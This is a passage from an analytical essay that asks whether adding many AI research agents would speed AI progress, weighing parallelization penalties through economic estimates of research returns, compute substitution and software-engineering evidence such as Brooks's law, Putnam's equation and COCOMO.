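The standard equation makes a similar assumption about quality. Because it adds all research labour into a single quantity, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. The paper fixes this by separating the tasks AI can do from the amount of AI labour, but it keeps a constant λ, so Trammell's objection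 still applies.

### Three ways the ceiling could move

A fixed ceiling would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, but better technology can raise the ceiling. Trammell distinguishes three cases after AI has taken over research.

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the amount of research input, the conventional result survives.
- If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the general level of technology, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
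- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

In Forethought's model, each doubling of software doubles the AI workforce. Once the workforce reaches the ceiling, the pace of progress depends on the ceiling rather than the workforce. With r at Forethought's median of 1.2, progress then accelerates only if the ceiling doubles more than five times for every six doublings of the workforce.

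The higher r is, the less the ceiling would need to grow for each doubling of the workforce. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At 1.9, the ceiling would need to double only slightly more than once for every two doublings of the workforce.

Improving parallelization technology fast enough to keep up with the AI workforce could be difficult. Chan and colleagues write that, after full automation, even the present rate of efficiency gains would expand that workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the larger problem. But the workforce was growing slowly then, so this record is weak evidence of whether the technology could keep up with a much faster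 increase.

### What Trammell concedes

Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual evidence for one, and especially for its timing, is incomplete. If AI software has historically improved more slowly than the research input behind it, an explosion on fixed inputs won't happen in his model either. If it has improved faster, the outcome also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises.

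He also expects switching from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling sharply, because copies can share what they know without years of training. Forethought suggests that AIs could eventually exchange their internal states directly instead of communicating in words, and guesses that better coordination of this kind might be worth a factor of 3 to 10.

Such a jump could easily put the ceiling above AI 2027's 30-fold increase. Trammell replies that a ceiling remains even after a large jump, and that a workforce that keeps growing fast enough may reach it. His objection is therefore stronger against extrapolating to millions of agents than against AI 2027's factor of 3.

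AI could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers. Each copy could become more intelligent, with better judgement about which experiments to run. Some growth models also suggest that progress would be much faster if researchers didn't leave to start rival companies, and AI models presumably wouldn't leave.

Trammell considers the current sameness of AI teams a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI teams could eventually be more varied than human teams, because developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain.

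He argues that researchers could not avoid the ceiling by running every conceivable experiment at once and keeping the best result. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. With today's storage technology, light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that held them all. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they often need the results of one round to choose the next.

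How much of AI research has to happen in such rounds is an empirical question. Besides the experiment with growing teams of agents, Trammell's full paper suggests studying the history of improvements to a small model such as NanoGPT. A larger team could have found the improvements all at the same time if each would have worked without the others. But if many worked only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in sequence, and extra copies would have saved much less time.

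## What past research spending shows

The United States has already expanded its research workforce by almost as much as in the AI 2027 scenario, though it took about eighty years. Nicholas Bloom and coauthors estimated in 2020 that the effective number of American researchers had grown 23-fold since the 1930s. Yet by most measures productivity growth has stayed flat or slowed, as Ekerdt and Wu (2024) note in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*.

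Having 23 times as many researchers produced no extra speed, so taken at face value, the overall exponent p is about zero. But ideas may have become harder to find as the easy discoveries ran out. If they are now 23 times as hard to find, there may be no parallelization penalty for American researchers. Mixtures of the two explanations fit just as well. If λ is 0.5, for example, having 23 times as many researchers has the same effect as making the original researchers 4.8 times as fast, so ideas would have to be 4.8 times as hard to find to offset the gain.

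### One ratio and two unknowns

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set out the problem with a simpler relative of Forethought's equation. Technology improves at a yearly growth rate of

θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research, θ is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If technology and research both grow steadily, research must be growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty:

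λ × (growth rate of I) = β × (growth rate of A)

The two growth rates therefore give only the ratio λ/β, which is the r of the growth models. From 1948 to 2014, American research grew by 5.15% a year. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year. Dividing productivity growth by research growth gives an r of about 0.27.

Bloom and coauthors used a slightly different method and estimated β at 3.1, which corresponds to an r of 0.32. But that estimate sets λ to 1, which assumes no parallelization penalty. A λ of 0.75 with a β of 2.4 fits the same record about as well, and so do pairs in which both values are much lower.

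| λ | β | Immediate gain from 30 times the research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 30 times |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 13 times |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.9 times |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 times |

These pairs give the same results for the past, but their predictions for a sudden 30-fold increase differ by a factor of 15. The difference hardly matters while research grows slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the world's research effort is growing by less than 5% a year, but that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI does much of the research, forecasters will need to know the value of λ itself.

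Trends in AI software have the same limitation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, probably outpacing growth in research effort. This is evidence that r is above 1, and so that progress would accelerate once AI does the research, but it doesn't provide a separate estimate of λ.

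Newer growth models also rely on trends. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a simulation to trends in AI progress. In that simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. But calibrating a model to a steady trend can't determine how much of the gain would come from having more researchers.

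### Attempts to measure λ directly

A sudden change in research effort could make it possible to estimate λ and β separately, because λ takes effect at once and β only as discoveries accumulate. But American research and productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, as a result, 66 years of data provide about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations.

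They estimated λ anyway and got 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.9, so the data don't rule out that the number of researchers has no effect on productivity. Having 30 times as many researchers would cut the pace of progress by more than half at the low end of that interval and raise it about 20,000-fold at the high end.

Economists have also estimated λ for many other countries and periods, using various measures of research. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates and found an average λ of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. At 0.2, 30 times as much research would only double the pace. The average is higher among studies that measure research by labour and lower among those that cover only rich countries.

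Poor measures of research can also make estimates of λ too low. Erdil and colleagues give the example of a study that uses patent filings to measure research effort. If a change in the law leads companies to file more patents for the same work, measured effort rises while progress stays the same, and the study finds a heavy penalty that doesn't exist.

Evidence from individual companies looks more favourable. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, whose abstract Marginal Revolution posted in April 2026, studies US firms' patents over 45 years. It finds that patents per unit of research have increased, and that the percentage gain in patents from 1% more research has stayed flat or risen, which is a reason to doubt that returns to research inside companies are getting worse. But patents are an imperfect measure of progress, and two rival firms can each patent work that adds little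 to what the other has done.

The most informative data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Developers propose changes to it, and a shared network of computers tests them. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as the research input. They measured output by converting each gain in playing strength into the amount of computing power that would have produced the same gain. They had 255 measurements of the program's progress between 2013 and 2024, and the number of tests and the program's progress didn't always change together.

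Their estimate of λ is 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, so the 95% interval is about 0.24 to 0.55. Running 30 times as many tests would make progress 3.8 times as fast, or between 2.2 and 6.4 times across the interval. But that many tests would require more computing time as well as more ideas. If labour accounts for half of the effect, as in Forethought's equation, 30 times as many developers with the same computers would only about double the speed of progress.

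Stockfish should suit parallel work well, since people can propose small changes independently and test them on separate machines. Its estimated λ of 0.39 is therefore a reason, though a weak one, to doubt the 0.5 to 0.6 that forecasters use for AI research. Developers may run more tests when they expect quick progress, which would distort the estimate, and Erdil and colleagues can't determine in which direction. The data also include a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network to evaluate positions.

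The same data show that even the ratio r can be hard to measure. Dividing Stockfish's 55% yearly improvement by the 23% yearly growth in tests gives an r of 2.4, but the full statistical model gives 0.83. The first estimate implies that software progress would accelerate under full automation, while the second implies that it would slow down.

For four other areas of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing papers. They combined these with a deliberately vague initial guess, shown in the last row.

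| Area | λ | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.3 to 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.5 | 0.3 to 6.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 2.1 | 0.4 to 11 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.3 | 0.2 to 5.8 |
| Initial guess, before any data | 1.0 | 0.08 to 13 |

A λ above 1 would mean that 30 researchers achieve more than 30 times as much as one. The table doesn't support that conclusion, because each interval includes everything from a severe penalty to none. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises this work, sensibly gives the chess result more weight. It also warns that better hardware may have made some of the past software progress possible, in which case less of that progress is due to the researchers.

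### Why human researchers are a poor guide to copies

Even a precise estimate of λ for human research might not apply to AI. When a country or a company hires many more researchers, it usually has to accept less able ones. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the number of American researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while their average ability fell by 49%. Most of the fall came from the expansion of college education, which brought in people who would not have qualified for research before.

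They inferred this from pay. People who left research had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers close to leaving the profession are less able than average. Earnings among researchers also became more unequal, as one would expect if their abilities had become more varied. In a 2026 update, Ekerdt and Wu estimated that researchers' ability fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. They also found that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They caution that differences in experience could explain part of the gap.

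A fall of this size could easily look like a parallelization penalty. Six times as many researchers with 51% of the ability provide about 3.1 times the labour. An economist who counted only the number of researchers would therefore calculate a λ of 0.62, even if the researchers never got in each other's way. This happens to be close to the λ of 0.6 that Forethought assumes for AI.

AI copies don't have this problem, because the last copy is as able as the first. Ekerdt and Wu's effect also depends on the share of the workforce that does research. It would stop once that share stopped rising, whereas a true parallelization penalty would continue as long as the number of researchers grew.

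Pay causes a similar error in studies that measure research by spending. If companies compete for the same scientists, part of any budget increase goes to higher salaries, so doubling the budget buys less than twice the research. Bloom and coauthors corrected for this by dividing spending by the average earnings of college-educated men. Ekerdt and Wu show that the correction is incomplete. When less able people enter research, average pay falls along with average ability, so dividing by average pay counts each newcomer as a full researcher. AI 2027 avoids this problem because it counts agents rather than dollars.

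Correcting for researchers' ability would raise the published estimates. If every study behind the average of 0.2 had counted researchers and missed a fall in ability as large as the American one, the true λ would be 0.2 / 0.62, or 0.32. Thirty times the workers would then bring 3 times the progress instead of 2. This is more an upper bound on the correction than a best guess, since some of the studies measured spending or covered countries where research grew less.

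Other differences between people and AI copies make the historical figures too optimistic. For example, copies are more alike than people are, and AI 2027's rough discount for this, 0.49, would bring the factor of 3 back down to about 1.5.

Past researchers also had more and more equipment. Ekerdt's *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024) attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to non-labour inputs, which grew much faster than the research workforce. A study that measures only the number of researchers counts the equipment's contribution as theirs. In AI 2027's calculation, the extra agents get no additional chips for experiments, so a λ from such a study would overstate what they can do.

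On the other hand, much of the duplication in an economy happens because competing firms keep their results secret, but copies working for one company can share everything. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most, and I know of no historical data set that would let us correct for all of them.

### Whether labour can replace chips

The value of extra copies also depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

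They measured how much more computing power companies used per employee in response to a large fall in its price relative to researchers' pay over this period.

Whitfill and Wu first measured compute in raw operations and got a σ of 2.58, meaning that when compute became 10% cheaper relative to pay, companies used roughly 26% more of it per employee. That estimate would make labour and compute good substitutes, so a company with plenty of AI researchers could manage without many more chips.

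They then counted how many experiments near the size of its largest models the company could run with its research compute. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more of these experiments. The estimates differ because the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper.

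The table shows what these values imply for AI 2027's workforce, using the same λ of 0.6 and labour share of 0.5 as the earlier comparison of growth models. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimated a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 between researchers and their equipment for American research as a whole from 1968 to 2019. The middle row uses the midpoint of that range, 0.75.

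| Estimate | σ | Workers 30 times as fast | Also 30 times as many | Gain from the extra copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Growiec and colleagues | 0.75 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 12 | 79 | 6.7 |

Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates deserves much confidence. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on it as on training, which was OpenAI's ratio in 2024 according to a press report. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and they had to estimate many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources.

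The assumed ratio weakens the second estimate most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fit, so the fact that the equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data is much weaker evidence than it seems.

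The first estimate has better data, but if raw compute were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result. Instead, the estimate falls from 2.58 to about zero. Growiec and colleagues' figure and Ekerdt's work on research equipment, which also favours a σ below 1, give further reason to doubt that labour replaces compute so easily. However, both concern the whole economy, where a researcher may need a telescope or a chemical plant rather than more chips.

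A σ of zero is probably too pessimistic for AI 2027's agents. Whitfill and Wu allow researchers to learn about large models from smaller experiments, but treat their skill at this as fixed. If extra agents found a way to get the same information from experiments half the size, the company could run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

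## Adding people to software projects

Software managers have added workers to projects since the 1960s and observed the effect on completion dates. Their experience is closer to AI 2027's question than national research statistics are, because each project has a known staff and a definite result. At least one AI forecaster believes that a particularly severe estimate of the parallelization penalty comes from this experience.

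### Brooks's law

In 1964, Frederick Brooks became manager of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. It came out late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," which is now known as Brooks's law.

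Brooks introduced his law as an outrageous oversimplification. It applies to adding people to a project that is already late. It doesn't mean that large teams are always slower than small ones, and Brooks thought very large systems needed large teams.

Brooks learned his most expensive lesson from a different mistake, when he assigned the detailed specifications for OS/360 to a group of 150 programmers instead of a ten-person design team. The design team's manager had offered to write them in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The programmers' manager promised to finish on time, and the programmers would otherwise have had nothing to do. The design team's manager warned that the larger group would also be three months late and would do worse work, and the warning proved correct. Brooks estimated that the lack of a coherent design added a year to debugging.

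Taken literally, this comparison means that 15 times as many people saved no time, which would make the overall exponent p zero. But the small team's ten months were only a forecast, because that team never got the job. Brooks had also divided a task that needed a single set of ideas among 150 people, rather than adding people to a late task.

*The Mythical Man-Month* gives a worked example of Brooks's law. Three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one, which leaves nine person-months of work and only two months to do it. The manager then hires two more people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. The other two complete two person-months of work during that month, leaving seven. All five people then need another 1.4 months, so the project finishes after 4.4 months.

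That is late, but the original three would have needed five months on their own. So training alone doesn't produce Brooks's law, even in Brooks's own example. His argument also depends on two other sources of extra work. The manager has to divide the work again, five ways instead of three, which wastes some of what people have already done, and testing takes longer. Brooks doesn't estimate how much work these add, but judges that the product ends up just as late as if nobody had joined. For that to be true, they must add about three person-months, a third of the work that remained.

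The same arithmetic can be repeated for AI copies that work at human speed but need no training.

| Who joins after two months | Finish if redividing and extra testing cost nothing | Finish if they cost three person-months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 months | 5 months |
| Two people who need a month's training | 4.4 months | 5 months |
| Two copies that need no training | 3.8 months | 4.4 months |

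The copies finish about 0.6 months sooner than the people in both columns, but they meet the four-month deadline only if the work is also easy to redivide.

### Pairs of workers

Brooks thought that communication was a worse problem than training. The effort of training rises in proportion to the number of newcomers. But if every worker has to coordinate with every other, n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A team that grows 30-fold, from 10 people to 300, goes from 45 pairs to 44,850, nearly 1,000 times as many.

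If coordinating with each colleague took 1% of a person's time, or 24 minutes of a 40-hour week, people in a group of 10 would each lose 9% of their time and people in a group of 50 would each lose 49%. The group's total output would fall as it grew beyond about 50 people, and in a group of 101, nobody would have any time left to work.

The thousand people on OS/360 formed about half a million pairs and finished the operating system, so they can't all have been coordinating with each other. The formula applies only when each part of a job affects every other part, and Brooks spends much of the book on ways to prevent that. One, from Harlan Mills, is to organize programmers like a surgical team. One person designs and writes the program while up to nine others test it, document it and maintain the tools. A project with 200 people then has 20 "surgeons", who form 190 pairs, compared with 19,900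 among all 200 people. When Brooks wrote, the idea had worked very well in a single small trial.

Some work can't be divided at all. Brooks's main example is debugging, where programmers often have to find one error before they can find the next. He concludes that a project's minimum length depends on its sequential steps, and that the maximum useful staff depends on the number of independent subtasks. This resembles the ceiling Trammell wants to add to growth models.

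Brooks was less pessimistic about large teams than his reputation suggests. He imagined ten programmers building OS/360, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one. As an upper bound, he gave them another factor of seven for needing less communication, and they would still have needed ten years. The real project had over a hundred times as many people. If communication cut each person's output by a factor of seven, the exponent on staff size would be about 0.6, and 30 times the staff would work 7.7 times as fast. These are round numbers in a thought experiment, but Brooks's worst-case loss is about the same as the penalty Forethought assumes for AI.

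### Tests on simulated and real projects

A company can't easily run the same large project twice with different staff, so researchers have used computer simulations instead. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick developed one that represents a software project as a system of quantities that affect each other over time. *The dynamics of software project staffing* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) used such a model to replay the staffing of a real project. Abdel-Hamid's *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* varied how often people left, how quickly the company replaced them and how long newcomers took to become useful. These differences added as much as 40% to 60% to a project's cost and duration.

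AI copies don't resign, and a company can start a new one whenever it has a free chip. If they avoided all of these delays, they would finish at most 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a human team that suffered badly from them. This gain is useful but small compared with a 30-fold increase in workers. The estimate comes from a simulation, so it also depends on the builders' assumptions about newcomers.

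In surveys of real projects, smaller teams have mostly done better. Blackburn, Scudder and Van Wassenhove (2000), in *Concurrent Software Development*, collected 145 responses about recent projects in the United States, Japan and Europe. They also asked the 96 European respondents about team size. Firms that had cut their development time by more than 25% over five years tended to have smaller teams at every stage except the first, when developers find out what the customer needs. At that stage, a larger team may notice more. The survey's measure of speed is weak because it relies on managers' guesses of how long the same product would have taken five years earlier.

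QSM, a company that estimates the cost of software projects, found in its own data that large teams didn't take notably longer than average. They were somewhat faster on small products, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. Large teams also produced more defects, and cost about three times the average for a product of 50,000 lines and almost eight times the average for one of a million. If most of that cost is wages, companies employed several times as many people for hardly any extra speed, which again puts p near zero.

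Neither data set shows how the same project would have gone with fewer people. Managers assign large teams to work they expect to be difficult, and add people when a project is in trouble. Either habit would make large teams look slow even if every extra person helped. Blackburn and colleagues also found that good people, early prototypes and less rework explained 35% of the differences in speed, so a firm with small, fast teams may be fast because it is well run rather than because its teams are small.

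### Does open-source output rise faster than team size?

Open-source projects keep public records of who changed their code, so researchers can count contributors and measure their output over many years. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (Sornette and colleagues, 2014) studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. The researchers divided each project's history into periods of equal length and compared the number of contributors with the amount of work, measured by commits (sets of changes added to the shared code). Output rose in proportion to the number of contributors raised to an average power of about 4/3. Twice as many contributors therefore produced about 2.5 times as much, and at that rate 30 times as many would produce about 93 times as much.

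Scholtes and coauthors studied 58 projects and found the opposite, that output per person falls as teams grow. The two sides of the dispute are named after Aristotle, for the idea that a whole is more than its parts, and Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too.

*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), which defends the 4/3 result, points to a difference in the samples. Scholtes and coauthors chose from GitHub's 100 most popular projects and required at least 50 active developers. Only 30 of the 164 projects behind the 4/3 result were that large, and among them the gain in output per person tended to disappear. For large projects, the two sides therefore disagree about whether output per person stays constant or falls as the team grows.

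Later work fits this pattern. *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity* (Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2019) studied the same question in millions of groups on two platforms, rather than a few hundred popular projects. According to *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), Murić and coauthors found that output rose faster than team size in GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors, but that the effect weakened beyond ten contributors. The review also describes evidence that teams are more productive when a few developers do most of the work and incorporate occasional contributions from everyone else, an arrangement that closely resembles Mills's surgical team.

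Even for small groups, an exponent above 1 doesn't show that collaborators make each other more productive. A contributor counts as active only after contributing, so a busy month raises both the output and the head count. Volunteers can also put in more hours when a project becomes exciting, while an AI agent already works round the clock. Commits are also an uneven measure of output, since a single commit may fix a spelling mistake or replace half the program.

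The 164 projects were also smaller than the workforce in AI 2027. The largest had about as many contributors as OpenBrain has researchers before it adds any agents. Nobody in this dispute has data on teams of between 1,700 and 50,000 workers.

### Putnam's fourth power

Companies that bid for software contracts have to predict what a shorter schedule will cost, and the formulas they use imply a value for the exponent.

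The harshest comes from Lawrence Putnam, QSM's founder. In the late 1970s, Putnam, in *Example of an Early Sizing, Cost and Schedule Estimate*, related the size of a program to effort and time:

S = C × K^(1/3) × t^(4/3)

For a given number of lines of code and a given technology, K × t⁴ must stay constant, where K is the total effort in person-years and t is the development time. Finishing in half the time therefore takes 16 times the effort. That effort has to fit into half as many months, so the project needs 32 times the staff. Speed is proportional to the number of staff raised to the power 1/5, so 30 times the staff would work only about twice as fast.

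In Putnam's example, a program of 98,475 lines takes 23.6 person-years to write on a 2-year schedule and 35.4 on a 1.81-year schedule, so finishing ten weeks sooner takes 50% more effort. Putnam's model also limits how quickly a project can add staff, and under that limit 1.81 years is the shortest possible schedule for this program.

This limit makes the estimate of a twofold speedup from 30 times the staff hard to take seriously. In Putnam's own example, the program needs an average of about 20 people at the fastest schedule. A 30-fold increase to that level would have to start from two-thirds of a person, or one part-time programmer.

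There is also much less evidence for the fourth power than its influence suggests. Putnam and Thayer wrote that a substantial amount of data supported it, and Putnam cited some 400 systems in favour of the general approach. In a recollection that QSM published, he describes comparing several candidate equations using 19 product releases from one organisation. *Putnam's software equation debunked* (2024) examines the published derivation and finds a graph of 13 projects, with its main line running through nine of them.

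The graph also has a statistical flaw. Putnam plotted productivity (S/K) against a measure of difficulty (K/t²). Effort (K) is in the denominator of the first and the numerator of the second, so any project with unusually high effort looks both difficult and unproductive. Han Suelmann showed in 2014 that suitable random numbers can produce the same pattern.

Ross Jeffery had already looked for the pattern in 47 commercial projects in 1987 and didn't find it. In Jeffery's data, productivity falls as total effort rises but hardly depends on the schedule. The same algebra that gives 0.2 for Putnam's equation gives about 1.1 for Jeffery's, which means no penalty. That isn't believable as a law either, because a well-run project may both finish quickly and take little effort. Data sets of this kind can evidently give very different answers.

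### COCOMO's limit

The other well-known cost model is COCOMO, which Barry Boehm introduced in 1981. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) describes a later version, which Boehm's group calibrated on 161 projects. The model estimates a normal schedule for a product, then adds effort if the project must finish sooner. Dividing effort by time gives the average staff size.

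| Time, compared with normal | Effort | Average staff | Speed | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 85% | 1.14 | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 1.43 | 1.91 | 1.33 | 0.45 |

The scale stops at 75% of the normal schedule, which takes slightly less than twice the normal staff. The exponent falls within that range, from 0.55 for the first 34% of extra staff to 0.36 for the rest. Extending the overall exponent of 0.45 to 30 times the normal staff would make the project 4.6 times as fast, but the model gives no basis for extrapolating that far.

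### Where the 0.4 comes from

In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, the writer who used an exponent of 0.4 said it was about the harshest penalty they had heard of. They believed it came from studies of software engineering but didn't name any.

The 0.4 figure could plausibly come from COCOMO, whose figures near the end of the scale are 0.36 and 0.45, or from Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 0.39 for Stockfish, though that estimate counts tests instead of people. Putnam's 0.2 can't be the source, and it implies more sharply diminishing returns than 0.4 does. Without a citation, 0.4 is a reasonable guess about software projects but isn't clearly based on any measurement.

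The 0.4 from software projects is an estimate of the labour exponent λ, because programmers rarely have to wait for scarce chips. If they all worked twice as fast, the product would be ready in roughly half the time. Applying the figure to AI research requires a further reduction for limited experiment compute. The last column of the table includes this reduction, based on AI 2027's assumption that 30 times the speed brings 7 times the progress.

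| Basis | λ | 30 times the staff on a software project | 30 times the agents in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's equation | 0.2 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| COCOMO II, end of the scale | 0.36 | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| The forecasters' figure | 0.4 | 3.9 times | 2.2 times |
| COCOMO II, whole scale | 0.45 | 4.6 times | 2.4 times |
| Brooks's worst case | 0.6 | 7.7 times | 3.2 times |

AI 2027's factor of 3 is near the top of the last column. Most of these values would lower it to about 2, but each comes from extending a formula or a guess well beyond the projects it was based on.

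### Human newcomers and AI copies

The reasons why extra programmers slow a project down apply to AI copies to very different degrees.

New AI copies need almost no training, because each can start with everything an existing copy knows. In COCOMO II, a human team with three months' experience or less of the application, the machines and the programming tools needs 2.6 times as much effort as one with six years' experience. Every copy can start as experienced as the second team. The copies are also equally able, whereas Brooks cites measurements in which the best programmers in an experienced group were about ten times as productive as the worst.

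These advantages make each worker more productive, but most of them don't change how output grows with the number of workers. If every worker becomes 2.6 times as productive, a small team and one 30 times as large both produce 2.6 times as much, so the exponent λ stays the same. The exponent improves only when an advantage reduces a problem that gets worse as the team grows, as when a company hires faster than its experienced staff can teach.

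Communication is harder to judge. Copies can share text instantly and don't need a place to meet. In COCOMO II, a project takes about a third less effort when the team works in one place with the best communication than when it is spread across countries with only post and some phone calls. But copies that start with identical knowledge learn different things once they work on different tasks, and each then has to read about what the others learned. If a copy spent one second a day on news from each colleague, it would need 28 minutes a day to keep up with 1,700 colleagues and almost 14 hours to keep up with 50,000.

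A company would give each group of agents a lead agent and pass on only what others needed, much as Mills proposed for people. But someone has to decide what others need, and a wrong decision can lead two agents to build parts that don't fit together. Teams of agents have failed this way in experiments.

Greenblatt notes that AutomatedCorp's 50-fold speed already includes some benefit from AIs being better at coordinating and sharing what they know. Forecasters who start from that speed and also cite good coordination as a reason to choose a λ that implies weaker diminishing returns count part of that benefit twice.

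Dividing work and combining the results is still a problem for AI copies. In Brooks's example, adding people would have reduced the delay even after the time spent training them, but the extra work of redividing the tasks and testing the result eliminated that gain. Faster agents can redivide the work and test the result sooner, but using more agents creates more pieces to fit together.

Brooks argued that a good design has to come from one mind, or from a few minds that agree closely, and he would accept a system with fewer features to get this. AI copies may meet this requirement better than he could have hoped, because they are so alike. AI 2027 halves its estimate because of this sameness, which is a drawback when the company needs new ideas but useful when it needs 300 pieces of code in a consistent style. One copy still doesn't automatically know what another has decided, so sameness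 reduces conflicts without removing the need to check for them.

Putnam and Thayer insist that a company must choose its trade-off between time and effort before a project starts. An AI company that suddenly gets 50,000 agents will have some half-finished projects, and Brooks's warning applies to those. But AI research consists largely of experiments that last days or weeks, so within a few months the company would have planned nearly all its work in progress with the agents in mind.

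### One product or many projects

Exponents for speeding up one product may understate how much research gains from adding workers. All the parts of an operating system have to work together by its release date, whereas a research programme can contain hundreds of separate projects, many of which will fail without delaying the others. Gustafson's larger simulations avoided Amdahl's limit for the same reason, since the added processors took on more work instead of speeding up a fixed task.

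According to COCOMO II's formulas, an average project of 100,000 lines takes 20 people about 30 months, and a project of a million lines takes 117 people 71 months. The larger team has 5.9 times as many people and writes 4.2 times as many lines a month, so output grows as team size to the power of 0.81. Returns diminish much less in this case, where the work grows with the staff, than when people are added to finish a product of fixed size sooner, where the exponent is 0.45.

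With AI 2027's allowance for scarce compute, 30 times as many agents would produce 4.8 times the progress if λ is 0.81, and 2.4 times if it is 0.45. The forecast's factor of 3 lies between these results. An AI company's research mixes both kinds of work, so a λ range of 0.45 to 0.81 represents the cost models more fairly than 0.4 alone.

Lines of code can overstate progress when used as a measure of research output, though, because a second program is useful even if it resembles the first. Trammell points out that a company that doubles everything in a factory can make twice as many of the same goods, while duplicated research adds almost nothing. Running 30 times as many separate projects brings an AI company 30 times the progress only if it has a different, equally valuable idea for each project and enough chips to test them all.

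The results must also end up in one model. Brooks estimated that turning a working program into part of a larger system at least triples its cost, because programmers have to make it fit the other parts and test the combinations. AI companies do something similar when they combine their teams' improvements in the next training run. Some improvements will cancel each other out. The number of pairs of improvements that could interfere with each other grows in the same way as the number of pairs of workers, and testing one pair properly can take a separate training run.

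## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can run one AI agent on a task overnight, run ten or a hundred copies on the same task the next night, and compare the results. Brooks could not make this comparison for OS/360, because he would have had to build it again with a smaller staff. Most of the experiments with AI agents date from 2026. In some, a team does worse than a single agent, and in one, five agents do as well as 33.

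Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers hold fixed. Some give a team the same total number of tokens as a single agent, so each of ten agents gets a tenth. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) recommends this because a team given the same hours as one agent may simply use more tokens. Others give every agent the same number of hours, however many agents there are. In AI 2027, adding agents also adds tokens, so tests with fixed hours fit its question better.

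Tests with fixed tokens can still provide evidence about the labour exponent λ. Ten agents that each get a tenth of the tokens finish in about a tenth of the time. If they do as well as one agent with all the tokens, they are worth one agent working ten times as fast, and λ is 1. Equal performance with the same total number of tokens is therefore a very good result for parallel work, even though it looks like no gain.

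### Many attempts at the same task

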